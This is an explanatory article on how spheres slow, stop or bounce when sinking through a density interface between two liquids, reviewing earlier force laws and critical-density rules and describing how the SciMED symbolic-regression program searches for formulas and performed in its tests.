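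The size of $\sigma$ is unclear. Mortenfeld's team give the position uncertainty as about 0.3 mm, while Ynetnews reports tracking "down to thousandths of a millimeter". The smaller figure is hard to reach. A camera like the one that Verso and colleagues used, with 2,304 pixels along its longer side, would cover 200 mm of depth at 0.09 mm per pixel, so a thousandth of a millimeter would be about one ninetieth of a pixel. The two figures could describe different things. The 0.3 mm may include an offset that stays the same from frame to frame, which would make positions wrong without affecting speed or acceleration, and the random error might then be much smaller.

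Even with a position error of a thousandth of a millimeter, three neighboring frames don't give a useful estimate of the force. Smoothing the data, for example by fitting a parabola to all $n$ positions within a longer time $T$, reduces the error in acceleration to about $\sqrt{720/n}\;\sigma/T^2$. The table gives the resulting error in force for the example sphere, in micronewtons.

| Stretch of recording | Error if $\sigma$ is 0.3 mm | Error if $\sigma$ is 0.001 mm |
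|---|---|---|
| Three frames | 160,000 | 540 |
| 0.1 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.8 | 0.006 |

With a random error of 0.3 mm, the stretch has to last about half a second before the noise falls well below 15 micronewtons. But the example sphere would cross the interface in about 0.6 seconds if nothing slowed it down. Smoothing over half a second therefore flattens any short peak in the force and spreads it over a greater depth.

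This matters more for learning a formula than for plotting a curve. Random noise partly averages out over hundreds of trajectories, but smoothing blunts every peak in the same direction, and a program such as SciMED would build that error into its formula. With too little smoothing, a sufficiently complicated formula can fit the noise. Both problems are smaller for slow spheres. During recovery, when the speed changes over several seconds, the curves that Mortenfeld's team fitted differed from the measured speeds by only 0.06 mm/s on average.

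### Finding each sphere's density

Finding a sphere's density by weighing it and dividing by its volume is sensitive to errors in diameter, because volume depends on the cube of the diameter. For the smaller nylon spheres, an uncertainty of 0.021 mm in diameter becomes 0.7 percent in volume and about 7 kg/m³ in density, no matter how accurate the scale is.

A sphere's terminal velocity gives a much more precise measurement of its density, because it depends on the small difference between the sphere's density and the liquid's. Verso and colleagues used this method to replace the manufacturer's figures, which gave a range of 1033 to 1100 kg/m³ for one type of particle. They measured the terminal velocity in both layers and solved for density and diameter together.

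Mortenfeld's team could not simply read off the second speed, because most of their spheres had not reached it by the end of the recording. They fitted the last part of each trajectory, from the lowest speed onward, with a curve that levels off:

$$U(t)=U_\infty\left[1-e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau_{rec}}\right]$$

Here $U_\infty$ is the speed that the sphere is approaching, $\tau_{rec}$ is the time constant of the recovery, and $t_0$ is the moment at which the curve, extended backward, passes through zero. The terminal-velocity balance then gives the density:

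$$\rho_s=\rho_2+\frac{3\times11.68\,\rho_2\sqrt{\nu_2}\;U_\infty^{3/2}}{4\,g\,a^{3/2}}$$

For the example sphere, the second term is 3 kg/m³. If the fitted speed were wrong by 10 percent, that term would change by 15 percent, or less than 0.5 kg/m³. An error in viscosity matters even less, because viscosity enters under a square root. But an error in the density of the lower layer passes almost entirely into the result, and temperature changes alone can cause such an error. In the experiments by Simon Keren and colleagues, the tank's temperature varied between 16 and 23.5 °C, which changes the density of water by 1.5 kg/m³.

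The team tried values from 6 to 20 for the drag constant before settling on 11.68. Even at that value, the inferred density of one of the eight calibration spheres was off by 1.87 kg/m³, and the inferred densities were on average 0.28 kg/m³ too high. Eight spheres is a small sample for a correction applied to the whole data set, and the team used the same spheres both to choose the constant and to judge it.

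The upper layer offers a more independent check. The agreement with measured speeds there is good evidence for the drag constant. It is weaker evidence for individual densities, because a density error of 1 kg/m³ changes the example sphere's upper-layer speed by only about 4 percent.

In the lower layer, the predicted terminal velocities were on average 20 percent higher than the final measured speeds. The team attribute the gap to spheres that were still recovering when the recordings ended. That is reasonable, but it means the inferred density depends on extrapolating the curve. If the example sphere's true terminal velocity were its final measured speed, the sphere would be 0.7 kg/m³ less dense than the fit indicates.

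Errors of this size can change whether a sphere is predicted to bounce. In the example's two liquids, the dividing line, a terminal-velocity ratio of 0.142, corresponds to a sphere only 0.7 kg/m³ denser than the lower layer. That difference is smaller than the method's typical error of just under 1 kg/m³. In the experiments behind the critical-density rule, Camassa, Ding and colleagues (2022) found that the critical density rose linearly with the lower layer's density, so an accurate density for the liquid matters as much as one for the sphere.

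It is also somewhat circular to find a sphere's density from its trajectory and then use that density to calculate the stratification force along the same trajectory. The method assumes that only drag and net weight determine the sphere's final settling speed. If dragged-down liquid still pulled the example sphere upward with 3 micronewtons at the end of the fitted curve, the fitted density would be about 0.6 kg/m³ too low. The calculated stratification force would then be too small by roughly 3 micronewtons at every depth, including the depth where the sphere came closest to stopping.

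## Earlier formulas for the extra force

Researchers spent more than 25 years trying to predict this force before the 2026 equation, and their formulas give three kinds of result. A stopping threshold separates spheres that come to rest from spheres that sink through. A scaling for the minimum speed gives only the slowest speed a sphere reaches. A force law gives the stratification force at every moment, so it can be used in the equation of motion to calculate the whole path, including the minimum speed, any reversal and the retention time. The force can't be calculated from the minimum speed alone, because many different forces could produce the same minimum speed. The goal of the 2026 study was to find a force law.

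### Extra drag from a trailing column

In 1999 Srdić-Mitrović, Mohamed and Fernando published the first detailed study of drag at an interface of finite thickness. As Verso and colleagues describe it, they let particles up to about a millimeter across sink through a mixture of water and alcohol into brine. Each particle pulled a column of the lighter liquid down behind it. The researchers photographed the column, estimated its volume, calculated its buoyancy and expressed the result as an addition to the drag coefficient. Drag rose as much as tenfold. The particles slowed to a minimum speed and then sped up, which the researchers linked to the column breaking.

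Their formula for the minimum speed uses only conditions in the upper layer:

$$\frac{U_{min}}{\sqrt{N\nu}}=0.055\,Re_1^{1/2}\,Fr_1^{7/5}$$

For the example sphere, this formula gives about 6 mm/s, which is plausible, but the sphere's Reynolds number of 358 is far above the experiments' range of about 1.5 to 15. The formula also fails for lighter spheres. If the example sphere had a density of 1112.1 kg/m³, its terminal velocity in the lower layer would be 1.9 mm/s, but the formula would give a minimum velocity of 4.8 mm/s. The formula omits the sphere's net weight in the lower layer, which matters most when the sphere has almost stopped.

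When Verso's team plotted their own particles against this formula, each type followed a different trend, even where the Reynolds and Froude numbers overlapped with those of 1999. They attribute this to the minimum speed depending on five dimensionless numbers: the two in the formula, the interface's thickness relative to the particle's size, the particle's density relative to the upper liquid's, and the ratio of the two liquids' viscosities. The 1999 experiments varied the Reynolds and Froude numbers mainly by changing the diameter of one type of particle in the same liquids, so they could not show the effects of density and viscosity.

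An addition to the drag coefficient cannot describe a bounce, because drag is zero when a sphere stops and so cannot push it back up. The 1999 team did not need to describe one, since none of their particles reversed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the particles kept sinking because the Reynolds numbers were too low for an upward jet to form, and because alcohol, which diffuses faster than salt, let the dragged-down liquid mix with its surroundings sooner.

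### The first bounce and a model with a second body

Abaid, Adalsteinsson and colleagues (2004) first reported the reversal in *An internal splash*. They dropped glass beads 5 mm across through fresh water into brine with a density of about 1039 kg/m³. All the beads were denser than the brine, with densities starting at 1040 kg/m³. The lightest sank through the interface, rose, and then sank again.

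Light bends as it passes through such an interface, so the reversal could have been an optical illusion. To rule this out, Abaid and colleagues repeated the drop near the front wall of the tank, where there was almost no distortion, and near the back wall, where the distortion was severe. The bead reversed in both places.

Their model adds a second moving body, a parcel of dragged-down liquid with mass $m_e$, speed $u_e$ and density $\rho_e$, which stays 1.5 mm above the bead. Written with downward speeds as positive, the bead's equation is

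$$m\frac{dU}{dt}=(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s\,g-F_D(2U-u_e)$$

where $m$ is the bead's mass and $F_D$ is the drag force at the speed in parentheses. While the parcel keeps pace with the bead, $2U-u_e$ equals $U$ and the drag is ordinary. If the bead has stopped and the parcel is rising, $u_e$ is negative, the speed in parentheses is positive, and the drag pushes the bead upward. This is how the model produces a bounce, which no formula based on the bead's speed alone could do.

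Two more equations govern the parcel:

$$m_e\frac{du_e}{dt}=m_e\,g\,\frac{\rho_e-\rho_f}{\rho_e}-F_D(u_e-U),\qquad \frac{d\rho_e}{dt}=(\beta_0+\beta_{turb}|U|)(\rho_f-\rho_e)$$

In the first equation, $\rho_f$ is the liquid's density at the parcel's height, and the parcel rises when it is lighter than the liquid there. The second equation describes mixing, which gradually brings the parcel's density to that of its surroundings. With the team's value for $\beta_{turb}$, mixing removes about 60 percent of the density difference for every centimeter the bead sinks. When the team raised $\beta_{turb}$ by 60 percent, the dip in speed disappeared.

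In the published equations for this model, the parcel sits at a fixed distance from the bead and acts on it only through drag. Abaid's team tuned the mixing constants mainly on the lightest bead, kept them for the rest, and adjusted only the parcel's mass from bead to bead. Although the equations contain no spring, Mortenfeld and colleagues describe the model as a virtual spring, with an artificial spring length and at least five constants fitted separately to each trajectory.

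The model still cannot predict how a new bead will move, because it gives no way to choose the parcel's mass. The fitted masses ranged from a third to two-thirds of the bead's own mass, with no clear dependence on the bead's density. The result is also sensitive to this mass. If the parcel is too light, the bead never reverses, and if the parcel is too heavy, the bead loops repeatedly and never leaves the interface.

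The model also did not reproduce the slow descent after the bounce. The lightest bead sank 25 mm in 6 seconds in brine alone, but took more than 30 seconds to sink that far after crossing the interface. Abaid and colleagues concluded that a thin layer of fresh water stayed on the bead after the plume had left, and mixed away only as fast as salt could diffuse into it. Their model has a single parcel of fresh water, so it cannot represent both the plume that rises away and the layer that stays on the bead.

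### A force law from measured paths

After calculating the stratification force from recorded paths, Verso's team found that it grew roughly in proportion to depth inside the interface, peaked near the bottom edge, and then faded roughly exponentially in the lower layer.

They compared the measured extra force with four drag formulas other researchers had developed for liquids whose density changes steadily with depth. One of them multiplies the ordinary drag coefficient by $1+1.9\sqrt{Ri}$, where $Ri=a^3N^2/(\nu U)$ compares buoyancy with viscosity. None of the four reproduced the force's rise and decay. These formulas depend only on present conditions, and $N$ is zero in a uniform layer, so they predict that the extra drag vanishes as soon as a particle leaves the interface, but the measured force lasted much longer.

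The team therefore attached a volume of light liquid, $V_c$, to the particle:

$$F_S=(\rho_f-\rho_1)V_c\,g$$

The volume stays constant at $V_{c0}$ while the particle is inside the interface. Below the interface it shrinks exponentially, with a time constant $\tau_c$. The team fitted both quantities to their data:

$$V_{c0}=0.13\,Fr_1^{3/4}\,V_s,\qquad \tau_c=\frac{13\,a}{U_2}$$

This is a full force law because the properties of the particle and the liquids determine everything in it, and the equation of motion then gives the path. It reproduced the speeds of all four types of particle in the experiments. Verso and colleagues also applied it, without refitting, to trajectories they had digitized from the 1999 study, and it matched the minimum speeds and the recovery well. They had to infer the size and density of those particles from their terminal velocities.

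The volume $V_c$ is partly a mathematical convenience, and the team warn that it need not be the volume of any visible wake. For the fast glass beads, the formula gives a $V_c$ of about one and a half times the bead's own volume.

For the example sphere, which enters with a Froude number of 2.3, $V_{c0}$ is 24.5 percent of the sphere's volume, just short of the 25 percent that would hold it still. The sphere does not quite stop, because it leaves the interface at about 34 mm/s and the attached volume shrinks as the sphere slows. A numerical solution with the drag law used earlier gives a minimum speed of about 8 mm/s, roughly two seconds after the sphere leaves the interface.

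The same balance of forces implies that a sphere only slightly less dense than 1115 kg/m³ could stop. That threshold is almost certainly too high, since the line between bouncing and sinking through in the salt-water experiments by Mortenfeld's team corresponds to about 1112.7 kg/m³ in these liquids. The threshold is probably too high because the formula for $V_{c0}$ contains the Froude number but not the Reynolds number. At a high Reynolds number, the layer of liquid that clings to a sphere is thinner relative to its diameter, and the formula is based on particles with Reynolds numbers of 106 or less.

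A more serious problem is that the law lets the attached volume shrink only once the particle leaves the interface, so a particle that stops inside the interface keeps all its light liquid and stays there forever. Verso and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unsuitable for such cases. The entrained-film model later removed this restriction by letting the film drain everywhere.

### A critical density

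Camassa and colleagues, in *Critical density triplets for the arrestment of a sphere falling*, asked the narrower question of how dense a sphere can be and still stop in a given pair of liquids. They used glass beads 5 mm across in salt water, with interfaces 8 to 10 mm thick. Finding one critical combination took at least ten freshly poured tanks, because they had to adjust the lower liquid until a given bead just came to rest. They counted a bead as at rest when its speed fell below about 1 mm/s, since noise in the recordings kept the measured speed from reaching zero.

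A straight line fitted the results closely:

$$\rho^*=1.03\,\rho_2-0.0295\,\rho_1$$

In the example, the threshold is $1.03\times1112-0.0295\times1100$, or 1112.9 kg/m³. The sphere's density is 1115 kg/m³, about 2 kg/m³ above the threshold, so the sphere should not stop.

If the two layers had the same density, no sphere denser than the liquid could stop, so $\rho^*$ should equal that density. The fitted line puts it 0.05 percent higher. For liquids like those in the example, this offset is 0.55 kg/m³, more than half of the 0.9 kg/m³ between the threshold and the lower layer's density. The true threshold is probably a little lower, which strengthens the conclusion for the example sphere.

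Camassa's team also derived a critical density for the sphere from potential energy. A sinking sphere loses potential energy, but it raises the liquid's potential energy by dragging light liquid down and displacing heavy liquid upward. If the sphere is only slightly denser than the lower layer, the liquid briefly gains more energy than the sphere loses, so the total energy has to rise before it can fall again. This barrier can stop the sphere. For a denser sphere, the total energy falls throughout the descent. The critical density is the one at which the barrier just disappears.

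Every version of this threshold in which the critical density equals $\rho_2$ when the layers have equal densities has the form $\rho^*=\rho_2+k(\rho_2-\rho_1)$. Comparing this form with the stopping condition for the film shows that $k$ is the volume of light liquid attached to the sphere divided by the sphere's own volume.

| Source of the threshold | Critical density in the example (kg/m³) | Equivalent share of light liquid |
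|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate from the total volume a sphere displaces downward | 1118.0 | 50% |
| Energy theory, infinitely thin interface | 1113.0 | 8.2% |
| Straight line fitted to the experiments | 1112.9 | 7.6% |
| Energy theory, interface as thick as in the experiments | 1112.3 | 2.9% |

The estimate in the first row treats all the liquid that a passing sphere shifts downward as attached to the sphere, and it is far too high. For the last row, Camassa and colleagues report an error below 1 percent, but they measure it against the difference between the critical density and the *upper* layer's density. Whether a sphere stops depends on the much smaller difference between the critical density and the lower layer's density. In their measurements, this smaller difference was between 3.6 and 6.2 percent of the density difference between the layers. The theory predicts 2.9 percent, which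 is only about half to four-fifths of the measured values.

### Why density is not enough

The critical-density line roughly fits the salt-water spheres of Mortenfeld's team, but some of their glycerol spheres bounced well above it.

The experiments suggest that viscosity was the cause. The spheres were the same size in both series, so size cannot explain why only one series agreed. Camassa and colleagues had covered the density ratios between the glycerol layers, but not the viscosity of the lower layer, which reached more than eight times the value in the example.

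A rule based on density alone gives the same threshold for any two pairs of liquids with the same densities, even if one pair is as thin as water and the other as thick as oil. The rule worked in salt water because salt barely changes the viscosity, so the densities largely determine how fast a sphere of a given size sinks and how much liquid it drags along. The coefficients 1.03 and −0.0295 account for the remaining effects, so they are specific to spheres in salt water with interfaces of a certain thickness. The energy theory has the same limit because it assumes liquids without friction. In glycerol, the threshold also depends on viscosity, which the rule leaves out.

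### The minimum speed and the lower layer

Wang and colleagues released five nylon spheres in each of 15 tests, varying the two densities and the interface's thickness. They measured each sphere's density to 0.01 kg/m³ by letting it float in a tank of liquid whose density changed gradually with depth, then sampling the liquid at the level where it floated.

Such precision was necessary because a small change in density could reverse a sphere's motion. When the lower layer's density dropped from 1123.66 to 1122.39 kg/m³, the lightest sphere went from rising at up to 4.9 mm/s to sinking at no less than 6.8 mm/s. The interface's thickness had a weaker effect. In another series, the team repeated the releases in a single tank every 24 hours as diffusing salt thickened the interface from 3 to 13 cm, which was just enough to stop the same sphere from bouncing.

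Of the quantities the team varied, the Reynolds number in the lower layer best predicted the minimum speed:

$$\frac{U_{min}}{U_1}=c_1Re_2+c_2$$

The experiments gave $c_1=0.0049$ and $c_2=-0.118$ for spheres with a Reynolds number of about 252 in the upper layer. Unlike the 1999 formula, this one can give a negative speed, which means a bounce. The speed reaches zero at a lower-layer Reynolds number of 24, compared with 37.5 in the corresponding simulations. Wang's team think the experimental spheres may have left the camera's view before reaching their terminal velocity, which would make the measured $Re_2$ too low.

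For the example sphere, with $Re_2=122$, the formula gives a minimum speed of 26 mm/s, which is impossible because the sphere's terminal velocity in the lower layer is only 18 mm/s. Part of the error comes from the coefficients, which change with the upper Reynolds number (358 for this sphere). But the straight line also has a limited range. Even at an upper Reynolds number of 252, it would cross the terminal velocity when $Re_2$ reached about 127, so the true relation has to bend before then.

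The threshold for bouncing also depends on the Froude number and the upper Reynolds number. In simulations with a Froude number of 2.6, the threshold rose from 29 to 41 as the upper Reynolds number increased from 147 to 349. At a Froude number of 5.6, it was 25.5 for the fastest of these spheres. For most of the slower ones, the team found no threshold above 13, the lowest value it simulated.

Since the lower Reynolds number depends on how much denser the sphere is than the lower layer, Wang and colleagues also wrote the minimum speed in terms of density:

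$$\frac{U_{min}}{U_1}=c_3\sqrt{\frac{\rho_s-\rho_2}{\rho_2}}+c_4$$

If the drag coefficient were constant, the first formula would give exactly a square root. With the drag law used for the example sphere, the exponent would be 2/3 instead of 1/2. The two exponents are hard to distinguish by measurement over a narrow range of densities.

Mortenfeld's team tested both versions. The Reynolds-number formula fitted their salt-water spheres reasonably well when $Re_2$ was below 100, but failed for faster spheres and for the glycerol mixtures. The density version also worked in salt water, but no single set of coefficients fitted both kinds of liquid. The Reynolds-number formula's failure in glycerol is more surprising, because the Reynolds number already includes the lower layer's viscosity. The team take this as a sign that the upper layer's viscosity matters separately.

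### The missing force law

Even an exact formula for the minimum speed would not give the retention time, because two spheres can slow to the same speed, yet one may lose its light liquid within seconds while the other carries some of it for a minute. A 2023 machine-learning study predicted how long an interface delays a particle, but like the minimum speed, the delay is a single number and does not give the particle's path.

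None of the earlier force laws could predict a bounce from the properties of the sphere and liquids alone. Abaid's model needs a fitted mass for every bead, Verso's predicts that any particle that stops inside the interface stays there, and the entrained-film model needs a film volume that its authors inferred from the sphere's own minimum speed. Mortenfeld's team report that they tried several predictive models, including a data-driven one, but could not reach a unified account without measuring in detail how the sphere and the liquid act on each other.

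## How SciMED searches for a formula

Verso and her co-workers chose the form of their force law, a volume of light liquid that shrinks exponentially, and then fitted the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well as the constants. A computer assembles formulas from a list of variables and operations, compares each one with the data, and reworks the ones that fit best. A person can read and check the resulting equation, whereas a neural network's prediction may depend on millions of internal numbers.

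The method is older than the current wave of AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces one of its most successful forms to John Koza's 1992 work on genetic programming, and describes how Schmidt and Lipson used symbolic regression in 2009 to recover conservation laws from recordings of moving objects.

### Formulas as trees

Many of these programs store a formula as a tree. Each fork holds an operation, and each tip holds a variable or a number.

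The parameter $\Pi$ can illustrate the search on a small scale. Let $p$ be how much denser the sphere is than the lower layer, and $q$ the density difference between the layers. If the liquids are equally viscous, $\Pi$ is $p/(p+q)$, or 3/15 for the example sphere. Suppose a program isn't given this formula and has data on only three spheres, with $(p, q)$ values of (3, 12), (1, 9) and (6, 6). Their values of $\Pi$ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5.

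A genetic search starts with random trees, say $p/q$ and $p\times(p-q)$. Mutation changes one randomly chosen part of a tree, and here it turns the minus sign into a plus. Crossover then swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. If the tip $q$ in the first tree trades places with the branch $p+q$ in the second, one of the two new trees is the right formula:

```
    ÷                ×                  ÷
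   / \              / \                / \
  p   q            p   +              p   +
                      / \                / \
                     p   q              p   q

 first tree     second tree,       after crossover
                after mutation
```

| Formula | Where it came from | Average error | Elements in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p/q$ | random start | 0.19 | 3 |
| $p\times(p-q)$ | random start | 11.9 | 5 |
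| $p\times(p+q)$ | mutation | 42.1 | 5 |
| $p/(p+q)$ | crossover | 0 | 5 |
| $p\times q$ | crossover | 26.7 | 3 |

The mutation made a bad formula worse, but it created the branch needed to build the right formula. This is why genetic searches keep some poor formulas at random. A real search goes through thousands of trees, and most changes don't help find the right formula.

With noisy data, a longer formula can nearly always fit a little better by following the noise, so programs add a penalty for length. With a penalty of 0.05 per element, the right formula has a lower (better) score than $p/q$, 0.25 compared with 0.34. If the penalty is raised to 0.10, $p/q$ scores 0.487 and the right formula scores 0.500, so the program would choose the wrong one. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, because it can't be determined from the data.

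Trying every formula soon becomes impractical as formulas get longer. With six variables and the four operations of arithmetic, there are $C_n\,4^n\,6^{n+1}$ trees with $n$ operations, where $C_n$ counts the possible tree shapes (1, 2, 5, 14 and so on).

| Elements in the tree | Possible trees |
|---|---|
| 3 | 144 |
| 5 | 6,912 |
| 9 | 28 million |
| 13 | 150 billion |
| 17 | 940 trillion |

Many of these formulas are duplicates, such as $p+q$ and $q+p$, but the count also leaves out numerical constants. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best answer in a reasonable time.

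### From a table of measurements to an equation

SciMED lets a scientist narrow the search by building in what is already known. In *A computational framework for physics-informed symbolic regression*, Simon Keren, Liberzon and Lazebnik (2023) describe it as a free Python package with four parts, each of which the user can switch off.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the scientist can restrict |
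|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, by hand | measurements | a table of variables and the quantity to predict | which variables exist at all |
| Selection of variables | groups of alternative variables | one variable from each group | the groups |
| Automated machine learning | the selected variables | a predictive model, its accuracy and some synthetic data | how much synthetic data, and how close to the real data |
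| Genetic search | real and synthetic data | formulas from repeated runs | the measure of error, and extra weight for favored variables |
| Las Vegas search | the same data | the formula with the best score | which trees to try most often, and parts that every formula must contain |

Simon Keren and her co-authors encourage scientists to convert their measurements into dimensionless numbers before the search. A formula made of dimensionless numbers always has consistent units, so the search avoids invalid formulas, such as those that add a speed to a density. Scientists can also supply combinations that physicists already suspect are important, such as the Froude number.

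There are often several ways to write such a number. A Reynolds number, for example, could use the speed in the upper layer, the speed in the lower layer or their average. The scientist puts these alternatives in one group, and SciMED picks one from each group. In one of the published tests, 33 variables fall into nine groups, four with seven alternatives each and five with a single variable. That allows $7^4$, or 2,401, selections. A genetic search recombines selections and swaps in alternatives from the same group, always keeping the best 5 percent. Cutting the variables from 33 to nine makes the later search about 660 times smaller for formulas with five tips.

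SciMED scores a selection using automated machine learning, which tries many standard prediction methods and keeps the best. It trains each model on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing.

If the final model is accurate enough, SciMED also uses it to generate synthetic data points close to the real ones, which fills gaps between measurements. The formula search then learns partly from that model's predictions. Simon Keren and colleagues warn that too many synthetic points could override the relationships in the real data, and they recommend adding 5 to 20 percent. However, the settings listed for their own tests include as many synthetic points as real ones.

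The genetic search for a formula works like the small example above, but with a more elaborate score. By default, it looks for the tree $g$ with the lowest value of

$$L=\tfrac13\left(\|e\|_1+\|e\|_2+\|e\|_\infty\right)+\psi\,|g|$$

Here $e$ is the list of errors, $|g|$ is the size of the tree, and $\psi$ is the penalty per element, normally 0.05. The three terms in parentheses are the sum of the errors' absolute values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest absolute error. SciMED runs this search 20 times from different random starts. If the same formula appears in at least half the runs and fits well, SciMED can stop there.

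Otherwise the Las Vegas search takes over. It draws random trees of 3 to 13 elements and fits a multiplier and an added constant to each, so every candidate has the form $\alpha f+\beta$. After every thousand trees, it shifts its sampling toward trees that resemble the successful ones. By default, it stops after ten million trees. With six variables, there are 15,000 times as many possible trees with 13 elements. In computer science, a Las Vegas algorithm always gives the right answer but takes an unpredictable time. SciMED's version is guaranteed to find the best formula only if it tries every tree.

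In the published tests, both searches could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so they could not find a square root unless the scientist had already put it in the table as a variable. This is a serious restriction for sinking spheres, because the drag law for the 10 mm spheres contains $\sqrt{Re}$, and Verso's force law contains $Fr^{3/4}$ and an exponential decay. With these settings, SciMED could not have found either law from the plain Reynolds and Froude numbers.

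### Tests on a settling sphere

Simon Keren and colleagues tested SciMED on formulas for a settling sphere, using computer-generated data. Test A used 400 samples, and each of the others used 10,000. In every test except B, they added 2 percent noise to the quantity SciMED had to predict.

The researchers compared SciMED with two other programs. GP-GOMEA is a general program that had produced the simplest formulas in a comparison of 21 methods. AI Feynman combines neural networks with techniques from physics, such as looking for symmetries. In *AI Feynman* (2019), Udrescu and Tegmark report that the program found all 100 equations they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier software found 71.

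| Test | Formula to find | SciMED | AI Feynman | GP-GOMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1+x_2x_3$ | correct | correct | correct |
| B, 33 variables | $1.33\,y_{30}\,y_{31}$ | factor 1.31, plus 0.03 | factor missing | factor 1.38 |
| C, 4 variables | $13.08\,\dfrac{(z_1-z_2)\,z_3}{z_2\,z_4^2}$ | factor 12.98, plus 0.04 | wrong | factor 13.14 |
| D, as C without $z_4$ | none | wrong, but short | over 50 terms | over 30 terms |
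| E, 12 variables | $0.125\,h_1h_2h_3^2h_4^2$ | factor 0.121, plus 0.07 | wrong | wrong |

Test C is the terminal-velocity balance solved for the drag coefficient, since its constant, 13.08, is four-thirds of 9.81, the gravitational acceleration in m/s². Its four variables are the densities of the sphere and the liquid, the diameter and the speed. Test B looks like the same balance in dimensionless form. Test A has the form of the equation for a fall without drag, in which speed equals initial speed plus acceleration times time. Test E has the form of the drag force equation.

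SciMED did best overall, but GP-GOMEA came slightly closer in test C, where its factor was off by 0.5 percent and SciMED's by 0.8 percent. SciMED's genetic search contributed less than its place in the program suggests. It solved only test A, and its formulas explained none of the variation in B or C, even though B was a noise-free product of two variables. The Las Vegas search found the right formula in each of these cases.

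In test D the team removed the speed from the table. The machine-learning model still explained 95 percent of the variation, because the speed depended partly on the remaining variables. The Las Vegas search, however, found nothing useful, and the other two programs kept adding terms until the team stopped them after 12 hours. Simon Keren and her co-authors treat a good model with a poor formula as a sign that a variable is missing. This sign is useful, but it could also appear with every variable present if the formula needed a square root or more elements than the search allows.

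The team then repeated test E with every combination of five kinds of hint, 20 times each. SciMED found the right formula in 65 percent of runs without hints and in 100 percent with them, and the hints also made it faster. But most of the hints were right. The team required every tree in the Las Vegas search to contain $h_1$ and made 80 percent of them contain $h_3$, and both variables belong to the formula. The only false hints they describe were extra weights for two irrelevant variables, which the genetic search could ignore. A false requirement would do more harm, since the team acknowledge that it could force SciMED to find a longer formula in which the false part cancels out, or prevent it from finding the right formula.

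The last tests repeated A and C 100 times at each of several noise levels, with noise in the variables, the quantity to predict, or both. The longer formula was more sensitive to noise, and the Las Vegas search tolerated more noise than the genetic search.

These results are encouraging for a program that has to work with measurements, but the comparison somewhat favored SciMED. The team designed the first five tests to show what SciMED's parts could do, and AI Feynman was already known to perform poorly on noisy data. The team also did not include Operon, which had been the most accurate program in the comparison of 21 methods.

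Keeping noise to 2 percent is also hard when tracking spheres. For a stratification force of 15 micronewtons, 2 percent is 0.3 micronewtons. By the earlier estimate for the example sphere, noise that low requires a random position error of only a thousandth of a millimeter and smoothing over a tenth of a second.

### A formula for the delay

Simon Keren and the same two colleagues next tried SciMED on real measurements, looking for a formula for how long the interface delays a sphere. They filmed 3,264 spheres, each 1 to 1.18 mm across, in 17 experiments and analyzed 2,039 of them. The team call the spheres polystyrene, but their density of about 2,500 kg/m³ is that of glass. Spheres this dense cross the interface quickly, and none was delayed by more than half a second. Their Froude numbers in the upper layer were between 19 and 54, compared with 2.3 for the example sphere.

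The team excluded many of the other 1,225 spheres because the tracking software lost them in the blurred interface. They also discarded any sphere that seemed to cross faster than expected, since a delay cannot be negative. But they calculated the expected time from an average interface thickness, which could be too large or too small for a given sphere. Discarding errors in only one direction makes the remaining delays too long on average.

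Nine measured quantities and gravity describe each crossing. These ten quantities involve three basic units (mass, length and time), so dimensional analysis reduces them to seven dimensionless numbers. One is the delay divided by the expected crossing time. The team supplied SciMED with 412 ways of writing the other six. In the table, $\bar U$ is the average of $U_1$ and $U_2$, and $\rho_0$ is again the average density of the two layers.

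| Type of number | Options | SciMED's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | 1 | $h/a$ |
| Speed ratio | 1 | $U_1/U_2$ |
| Reynolds-like | 6 | $\bar U a/\nu$ |
| Density ratio | 4 | $\rho_s/\rho_0$ |
| Density jump | 16 | $\rho_2/(\rho_s-\rho_0)$ |
| Froude-like | 384 | $\hat F=\dfrac{U_1}{h}\sqrt{\dfrac{a\,\rho_0}{g\,(\rho_s-\rho_2)}}$ |

These options allow 147,456 combinations, and SciMED compared about 43,000 of them. The six numbers are not all independent, because the team had calculated each sphere's diameter and density from its two terminal velocities.

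The Las Vegas search then proposed three formulas with nearly the same accuracy. The team recommended this one for the delay $\tau_d$:

$$\frac{\tau_d}{h/\bar U}=16.19\,\hat F\,\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_0}-0.5$$

The recommended formula accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the team's data and Verso's combined. Its average error was 0.24 crossing times, or roughly 0.07 seconds for a typical bead. One of the other formulas had a slightly smaller average error but followed the overall trend less closely.

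The best formula contains the density ratio as well as $\hat F$, although the team say in their abstract that it depends only on the Froude number. The density ratio ranged only from 2.20 to 2.53 among their beads. The usual Froude number contains the density difference between the layers, but $\hat F$ contains the difference between the sphere and the lower layer. The formula therefore predicts a delay even where there is no interface. For a bead sinking 40 mm through plain water, it gives a delay of about 0.8 crossing times.

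The terminal-velocity balance shows what $\hat F$ does measure. Substituting it for the density difference, and treating $\rho_0$ and $\rho_2$ as equal, gives

$$\hat F\approx\frac{U_1}{U_2}\,\frac{a}{h}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.75\,C_d}}$$

The speed ratio and the length ratio were already on the list. Multiplying them by the crossing time cancels $h$, so the first term of the formula is the time a bead needs to sink a certain number of diameters, about 50 for these beads. This makes physical sense because Verso's team had found that particles sink tens to hundreds of diameters before recovering their speed.

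For the team's own beads, $\hat F$ alone explained only 19 percent of the variation in delay, compared with 1 percent for the usual Froude numbers. The 75 percent figure is probably higher partly because Verso's four very different types of particle spread the data over a wider range. The team also refitted the two constants for Verso's particles, so using the formula to make predictions for a new kind of particle would require new measurements.

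For the example sphere, the formula gives a delay of 15 seconds, close to the roughly 10 seconds that Mortenfeld's team measured for spheres that slowed greatly. The agreement is probably luck, because the sphere's $\hat F$ of 1.7 is nearly 30 times the largest value among the beads.

### From the delay to the force

Simon Keren and her co-authors proposed a next step in which SciMED would use complete trajectories through the interface to look for the stratification force directly. This had been the hope from the beginning, as the Turbulence Structure Laboratory's announcement of the program, *Congrats to Liron for the first draft*, shows. The 10 mm spheres later provided the complete trajectories.

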